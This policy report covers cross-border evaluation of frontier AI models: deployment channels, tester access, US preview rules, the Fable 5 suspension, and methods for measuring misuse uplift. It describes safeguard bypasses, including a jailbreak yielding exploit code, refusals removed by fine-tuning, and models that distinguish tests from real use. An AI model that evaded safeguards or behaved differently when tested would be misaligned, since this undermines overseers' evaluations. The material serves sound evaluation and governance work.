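# Evaluating frontier AI models before cross-border deployment

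## How a foreign AI model reaches a country, and what that country must decide

A country that evaluates a foreign frontier AI model before deployment finds out what harm people could do with it, to decide whether and how to let it in. Most countries face this task because they import their best models. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. A system built in one country may cause harm in another, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

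In this report, the receiving country is the state, or the European Union, where people would use a model built elsewhere. The exporting country is the state where the developer is based, and it may control who abroad gets the model.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. The EU AI Act, in the definition that Open Future (2025) reproduces, requires that a model "displays significant generality" and that other firms can build it into a variety of products. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is low, since training a model with about a billion parameters typically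 takes that much computation. At 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones and puts it in a class with stricter rules, general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models up to one year behind the state of the art. A model can therefore drop out of the class as it ages, even though it remains as useful to a criminal as before. This definition also includes the best models that anyone can download, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that they are less than a year behind the leading closed models.

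People who download a model download its weights. A modern model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly one node acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months to improve the model's outputs. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. A hosted model stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and people use it over the internet.

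Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some of them into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the system around the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, monitoring of accounts, and rules about who may have an account. When only the weights are transferred, they come without the safeguards in the surrounding system.

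### Four ways in

EU law calls a model's entry "placing on the market", meaning the first time a firm makes the model available commercially, whether paid or free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists nine examples, including app stores, software libraries and physical copies. These can be grouped into four channels according to what a government can still do after the model enters.

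| Channel | Who controls the model after entry | Can anyone undo the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app or programming interface | The provider | Yes, the provider can, for one account, one country or everyone |
| A cloud company that resells access | The cloud company, on terms it agrees with the developer | Yes for a closed model; for an open-weight model, only that one service |
| A product with the model inside | The product's maker, and also the developer if the product calls a hosted model | In part, and at a cost to the product's users |
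| Downloaded weights | Everyone who holds a copy | No |

When a provider offers a model through its own service, every request passes through machines that the provider runs, whether it comes from a chat app or from another company's software through a programming interface (API). The provider can watch for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once, and switch the model off. Sometimes another government makes it switch the model off. On 12 June 2026, three days after the American developer Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the order so awkward to apply that it suspended both models for every customer, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Entry through this channel is therefore reversible,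 but the provider and the exporting country control whether it is reversed. A receiving country that wants the model switched off has to persuade or compel a foreign company, or block the service itself.

The involvement of a cloud reseller can help a regulator, because a large cloud company may have offices and data centres in a country where the developer has neither. It helps more when the model is closed, because the reseller can then end local access to its copy. If the weights are public, customers can move to one of many other hosts or run the model themselves.

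The third channel, products that other firms build on the model, is the hardest to see. A bank's customer service chatbot may run on a foreign model without customers knowing which one. This channel can also bring a model into a country where the developer never chose to sell it. Freshfields describes a developer that supplies a model to a firm outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The Commission generally treats the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly excluded such use, in which case the firm that built the product becomes the provider. Withdrawing a model is awkward here because applications in healthcare, finance and education are built on a small number of models. Bengio and colleagues warn that regulators struggle to keep track of all those uses and that repairs after deployment disrupt operations.

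Once a model's weights have been downloaded, there is "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Licence terms are little help. *Beyond the Binary* cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and removing refusals takes far less.

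In this last case, no single event marks the model's entry into a country. Once a developer anywhere posts the weights, they are available in every country with an internet connection, including countries where the developer has no customers and no plans to seek any. Stolen closed weights could arrive the same way. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

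### The four questions

Risk managers in other industries follow a fixed sequence: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this sequence from international standards. For a country receiving a foreign model, the sequence comes down to four questions.

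1. What can the model do for a determined misuser, meaning someone with harmful aims who puts skill, time and money into getting the most out of it?
2. Do the safeguards hold against that person?
3. Is the risk that remains tolerable?
4. What can the country require or block?

The first question testers try to answer is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means available, since a model that repeats what is in a library book adds little danger. Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding increase in danger to society "marginal risk", and caution that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than what was already out, can add up to a large increase. Often nobody can rule the danger out. In 2025, several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and they released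 the models with extra safeguards. Testing has also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up during testing.

The second question matters a lot for a hosted model, where filters and account monitoring may stop a misuser whom the model alone would have helped. It hardly matters for an open-weight model. If someone can remove the safeguards with modest effort, the country should assume that a determined misuser has the full ability found in answering the first question.

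The third question calls for a judgement that no test result can settle. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone looks at a particular product. That order seems right for governments too, because a government that waits for the results before deciding what it can tolerate will be deciding under pressure from whoever wants the model most. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting before the evidence is firm may lock in a poor policy, and waiting for it may leave people exposed.

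The answer to the fourth question depends mostly on the channel. If a model's weights are already public, a country may conclude that the model is intolerably dangerous and still be able to do very little about it. It can act against local hosts and products. Its other options, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or hardening the computer networks an attacker would target, don't involve the model itself.

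### Who knows what about the model

The developer knows what data went into training, what went wrong along the way and how the model did in the company's own tests, but it discloses only some of this. Outsiders cannot check by rebuilding the model, because that would cost too much. What companies publish is hard to interpret. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives precise test conditions or lets readers tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They do not think fuller publication would solve the problem, since many details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. Some outside testers get deeper access by contract, but the developer then has considerable influence over the timing and scope of the tests and over what the testers may publish.

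The exporting country's government comes next. It has legal authority over the company, and in the United States, a June 2026 executive order also provides for voluntary government previews of models above a classified threshold before anyone else sees them. In September the White House went further and sought to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British government testers saw them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By October it had reversed that position (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). A country without a specialist testing body should not count on seeing much before launch, since even a close ally that has one can be made to wait.

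Once an open-weight model is released, however, nobody can refuse a government access to it. Any government with the staff and computers can study the model as closely as it likes, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

### Approval, review and later action

Governments can step in at three points. Before release, they can require the developer to get an authority's approval, as drug companies must. Shortly before or after release, officials or outside experts can review the model, but the developer may go ahead whatever they find. Once the model is in use, an authority can demand information, impose fines or restrict it.

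The present arrangements grew out of voluntary promises. Those made by leading AI companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 included defining which risks would be too severe for them to deploy a model. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common approach, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed its declaration. Governments increasingly turned to testing models themselves, with national security in mind. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States reorganised its own testing body as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American executive order followed in June 2026, and the administration completed an accompanying testing framework in August.

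Most systems now in force are of the second and third kinds. In the EU, the provider of a model that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks, but it does not need a permit. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Three US states have their own frontier-model laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

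The federal American system is harder to classify. The August framework is voluntary and unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In a July CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied giving approvals for releases, while two unnamed sources said the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result "de facto" licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. On this evidence, the American system is formally a review, but it carries enough pressure that a developer may treat the outcome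 as a decision. It has no published criteria that a foreign government could consult.

A receiving country can require a company to get approval before selling a hosted service to its citizens, provided its market is valuable enough for the company to wait. It has no such leverage over a developer that posts weights on a foreign website and needs nothing from the country. For open-weight models, only the exporting country can make approval before release work.

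## Getting access to a foreign model before its release

A government that wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer's cooperation, and what it can learn depends on the access the developer gives its testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study, sorts this access into levels and rates the security risks. The study draws on consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the work. It covers testing firms and independent researchers rather than government regulators, but a developer has much the same reasons to worry about sharing its secrets with regulators.

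### What testers can learn at each level

With black-box access, testers can enter prompts, read the answers and see basic documentation. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, fine-tune the model, and read fuller documents about its training and safeguards. With white-box access, testers can examine everything, including the weights, the training data, the signals that pass through the network as it runs, and the developer's internal findings.

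A government worried about misuse needs to distinguish more levels of access than these, because turning off a model's filters lets evaluators test different things than access to its weights does. The table lists six levels. Its last column draws on the study's access–risk matrix. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access makes the attack easier but isn't the main way to carry it out.

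| What the testers get | What they can conclude | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, including the developer's test results | What the developer looked for and reports having found | High for accidental exposure, which could show attackers the known weaknesses |
| Ordinary use | What a customer could get from the model with the prompts tried | High for safeguard bypass, medium for theft by copying the model's answers |
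| Use with safeguards switched off | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards | No separate rating; a stolen login would give a criminal the same help |
| Further training | What the model can do once someone has adapted it for harm | High for tampering, safeguard bypass and use as a weapon |
| Weights and internal signals | How the model arrives at its answers, and whether prompting missed an ability | High for theft and accidental exposure |
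| Staff and internal records | Whether the developer's account of training and testing is complete | High for accidental exposure of training data, and for a rival using it to rebuild the model; no rating for contact with staff |

If a model helps a tester plan an attack during ordinary use, it can do the same for a customer. If it doesn't help, it may still be able to, because a filter may have stopped it or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Hurel and colleagues point out that testers can try only a limited number of prompts and that their own assumptions shape which ones they try. They also cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers who see only inputs and outputs may misjudge why a model behaved as it did.

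Testers need to run a model without its safeguards to find out what a determined misuser could achieve, and with them on to find out whether the safeguards would stop that person. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", including versions without safeguards where appropriate, but doesn't define "sufficient". Testers who can also train the model further can imitate a criminal who has obtained the weights and tuned them for misuse. Hurel and colleagues say that white-box access "probably" gives the most accurate picture of risk.

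### Security as a reason to refuse

The matrix's high rating for safeguard bypass through ordinary use is a weak reason to turn foreign testers away, because every customer will have the same access on launch day. Copying is a more serious concern. Someone who sends a model enough questions can train a second model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

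The risks grow when testers can read or change a model's weights. A person who can read the weights can steal them. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the weights the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a hidden fault in the model or remove its trained refusals.

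These ratings are expert judgements rather than counts of incidents. The study calls them indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. For a receiving country, the list of remedies may be more useful than the ratings. Developers can keep the weights on their own secured machines and let testers work there while preventing them from exporting anything. They can also log each session, screen the people involved and make logins expire automatically. A country without a secure computing centre could still test a model with its safeguards off, and even do some further training, on the developer's servers.

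Developers still often refuse access. In a September 2025 policy paper quoted by Hurel and colleagues, the British government found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need", partly because companies fear exposing commercial secrets and have no settled way to share it. No international standard specifies what a developer should hand over, so each testing body negotiates for itself.

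### The American government's place in the queue

The leading closed models come from American companies, and the US government now expects to see them first. In May 2026 it announced that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Officials wanted to understand new models' security implications before release.

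On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which broadened this early access by inviting developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to "trusted partners", the outside organisations that get a model early. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. A foreign government that counts as a trusted partner can start testing when the US government's early access period ends, but one that doesn't may have to wait for the public launch.

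The 30 days apply only to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The score a model needs is also classified. Officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

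The benchmark measures a model's ability in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress. A country mainly worried about biological weapons could therefore learn very little about that risk even if it were told that a model had fallen below the American threshold.

The order also contains a disclaimer, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the government used a different power.

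### The order to cut off foreign users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer networks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

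The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that it came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department relied on export controls, the laws that let a government keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The ban on foreign nationals applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

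Anthropic blocked American users too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The order, read literally, also barred the British officials who had been testing Fable 5's safeguards a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the cause of the order as "hotly debated". Some people attributed it instead to Anthropic supposedly sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

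*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere, including from a Chinese model. However, Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published a competing analysis.

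On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming work. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes the original order harder to understand, because the failure of the old safeguards had prompted it, yet a government body apparently thought well of them.

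Anthropic also promised the American government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, a share of its computing power for official tests, and staff to work with the testers. The government therefore had deeper access after the dispute than before it, but Anthropic made no such promise to foreign governments.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

At the start of August, the White House finished the framework that the June order had called for, and on 4 August it showed the framework to companies at staff-level meetings. It decided not to publish the text. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document simply because it was unclassified.

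Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to the version they plan to release, which makes the results more useful but leaves less time to fix problems.

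None of this settles whether an American developer may show a new model to another government. In August, Axios' sources could not say whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said US allies outside the process were left guessing. On 13 October, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

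In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's testers. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", in a remark to Politico that Stan quotes. The aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic had by then launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, and it did not give the model to the British institute.

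The evidence for the October reversal is a report in the Telegraph, a British newspaper. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters account, noted that neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions. According to the Telegraph, developers are now allowed to give Britain early access, but its report does not establish that other countries have the same permission or that Britain will keep it.

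The administration has since dealt with other matters. A new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On 3 December its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These auditors could one day give foreign governments a second source of information about American models, if the companies let them share their findings.

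### The dispute over American control

Conner makes the critics' case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the order against Anthropic made every later government request hard to refuse. On 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner objects that no statute authorises such a licensing system and that a president could use it to favour friendly companies. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

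*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that Washington can invoke sweeping national security powers over frontier AI but lacks consistent rules on when it should do so. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe models under a clear statute, which several bills in Congress would attempt to provide. But it argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases if officials applied that standard across the industry.

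A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence and foreign policy outlet, warns that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments abroad towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and close to the frontier. Other critics object to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to keep voluntary rules for such an important technology secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview.

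The administration's case starts with the risk that someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Removing Fable 5's safeguards altogether would put that ability within reach of hundreds of millions of users. Officials who have just learned of a bypass can't yet know whether it is narrow. A head start for American defenders also makes sense if a new model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. On licensing, the administration denies that it approves releases and cites the disclaimer in its order.

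The argument for a quick, temporary halt is good, but it is a weaker defence of how the government carried this one out, because the order singled out foreigners regardless of what they were doing with the model. Under the order, a British official could not test Fable 5's safeguards, but an American criminal could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to check passports.

Without such rules, receiving countries can't predict when a service will disappear or what they would have to do to get it back. RUSI describes the June events as moving decisions about who may use these models out of open politics and into national security, where foreign governments have little say.

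### What a country without a frontier developer can get

A country that relies on agreements can get whatever access the developer is willing to give and the exporting government will allow. Britain has done well this way. Its institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and leading companies gave it access before release though no law required it. Bloomberg described the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so developers got skilled testing in return. Few countries can offer that. A smaller country might more realistically ask for the developer's full test reports, a few weeks of ordinary use before launch, and supervised sessions with the safeguards off. It should also ask what happens to the agreement if the exporting government objects, since even Britain went without Mythos 5.1.

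A country can pass a law that makes access to a model a condition of doing business there. The EU has a legal right to demand access to general-purpose models, and other states could adopt similar rules. Such a law works only if the developer wants to do business in that market, and it cannot override a direct prohibition from the exporting country. A company whose own government forbids it to show the model to any foreigner will probably leave the foreign market rather than defy that government.

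Any country that waits for a model's release can get at least black-box access. Its testers can open accounts on launch day like other customers, but the safeguards will be on, and the developer may close their accounts if they keep asking about weapons. The testers will also learn about the model's dangers at the same time as the people they worry will misuse it.

An open-weight release gives foreign evaluators the model's weights and internal signals, but not the training data, internal records or access to staff, unless the developer shares them. Many countries will find it easier to examine a downloadable Chinese model in depth than a closed model from an American ally.

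That advantage lasts only as long as Chinese developers keep publishing their weights. If the Chinese government told them to stop, foreign testers would keep the copies they already had, but they would again have to ask the developer for access or buy an account to test each new model.

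## Measuring what a determined misuser could do with a model

A misuse evaluation starts with a specific threat, defined by who the attacker is and what they want to do. Testers choose tasks that represent the hardest stages of the attack and try to get the model's best performance on them. They then compare the results with what people can do without the model, and record what they did not test.

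### Naming the attacker

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent evaluations of this kind. Staff at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested whether an unreleased frontier model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The imagined attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500 in the first three domains and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one. The attacker had little scientific training, which in most domains meant at least one relevant college-level course but no degree in the subject. The plan had to aim at 100 or more casualties or, in the nuclear case, at getting hold of nuclear material and passing it on.

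OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), assumed a very different attacker. This attacker had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

A test result applies only to the kind of attacker the testers had in mind, but different kinds can overlap in practice. Someone with $7,500 could not retrain a large model, but could download a copy that a more skilled person had already stripped of its refusals. Wallace and colleagues point out that such "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available.

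A receiving country should probably draw up its own list of attackers rather than rely on the developer's. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

### Turning an attack into tasks

Safety engineers have long analyzed complex accidents by breaking them into smaller events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which estimated a probability for each event and combined the probabilities. An attack can be broken into stages in the same way, and the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do. Testers learn most from the stages at which attackers usually fail, because help with an easy stage changes little. In the Amazon study, experts scored each stage of a plan separately, from obtaining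 materials to avoiding the police.

The method works less well for AI than for reactors because it assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a general-purpose model. An evaluation can therefore miss a route to harm that nobody thought of.

Testers can't carry out the dangerous task itself, so they use harmless stand-ins. They may ask a model to find the error in an ordinary laboratory procedure, or ask volunteers to produce a harmless virus with the model's help. If the model does well, it has a skill that an attacker would need. The attacker would still have to combine that skill with many others, under worse conditions and without getting caught.

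### Bringing out the model's best performance

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model's behavior in ordinary use understates the danger because its safeguards are on and most people give up sooner than a determined misuser would.

Removing a model's refusals can change its test results substantially. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

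Tools help with some tasks much more than with others. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. In hacking exercises, the browser made almost no difference. The model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

A model's average score shows what a user can expect from one attempt, but an attacker who can recognise a good answer can try repeatedly and keep the best. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the American company released in November. In one test, models had to design DNA orders that would get past the checks suppliers run for dangerous sequences. Beam averaged 27.9% over all its attempts, ranking eleventh of 13 open models. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each target, Beam's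 score rose to 51.6% and it ranked fifth.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each hard hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching published software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

A bigger computing budget does not always help. OpenAI had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology question and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement. Letting the model choose among several next steps in a hacking task added only a little. A budget can also affect a score through the way testers count attempts that exceed it. Reflection stopped each attempt at a DNA design task after two and a half hours, and two of Beam's 30 attempts ran out of time and were excluded from the score. A useful test report therefore gives the time limit, the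 number of attempts and the tools, and explains how the testers counted failures.

### When the attacker can retrain the model

An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals and can also train it to be better at something harmful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release must include the changes an attacker could feasibly make. Otherwise the developer is testing a version that a determined misuser would not use.

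Wallace and colleagues made those changes themselves before the release in August 2025. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a browser and to solve problems from public datasets, OpenAI's own data and protocols with deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

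They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open Chinese models. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated o3 below that level, and the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on all but one of the company's main biology tests. It was generally the best of the open models in biology, by small margins, but could not match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Retraining hardly changed its hacking scores, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it got hints.

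OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High". That finding is somewhat credible because OpenAI used its best training methods and would have had trouble explaining away a bad result, but the company was judging a product it wanted to release. The paper acknowledges that nobody retrained the Chinese models used for comparison, so the study underestimates what an attacker could already have done with them. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Other limits would make it look less dangerous, since the training data were fairly small and the tools were simpler than those a specialist might build.

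The hacking result is now out of date. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too soon, which are weaknesses in long tasks generally. A later model that manages long tasks better could do much more damage with the same hacking knowledge.

The study also casts doubt on data filtering, a common precaution. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. A receiving country should not assume that filtering has removed an ability unless tests confirm it.

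The closest successor is a study of Inkling, a model the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also went further than OpenAI by arguing that showing a model does not advance the most dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to customise or handles images and sound may make an existing ability easier to use.

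Not every developer reports retraining its model as an attacker might. Beam's weights are public, but the biology chapter of Reflection's report describes no such retraining. Its biology scores therefore describe the model as Reflection released it, and a receiving country would have to study the worst case itself.

### Question tests and expert judgement in biology

Question tests are the cheapest way to measure knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Models now beat experts on many of them. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model earns credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. Beam got 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models Reflection tried scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above the 31% the test's makers give for expert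 biologists.

When every available model outscores the experts on a test, that test no longer helps a government decide which models to worry about. Question tests also measure knowledge rather than the ability to apply it. The chemistry test in Reflection's report is multiple choice and leaves out the most sensitive material, so a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through making a chemical weapon.

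Agent tests come closer to real work, because the model writes code, uses software and corrects its own mistakes. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks: designing DNA fragments, evading the checks on DNA orders, and programming laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory tests, a robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. A lack of hands-on skill often stops novices, and a robot can supply some of that skill to a person who has access to one.

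In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. If a specialist gets a dangerous and correct plan, that proves the model can produce one. Gupta and colleagues caution that it does not show whether ordinary people would get the same help, or how much of it they could have found online. An expert already knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer.

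### Trials with and without a model

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by having some people do a task with a model and others do it without, then having judges compare the results. Two trials from early 2026 tested novices on biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put them in a real laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave them problems to solve on a computer. The Amazon study and a small trial by Reflection assessed written plans.

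| Trial | People and task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices; laboratory tasks over eight weeks, with models and the internet or the internet alone | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | No significant difference; success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely with models, range 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices; eight sets of biology problems, up to 13 hours for the longest | 4.16 times as accurate with models | Range 2.63 to 6.87 |
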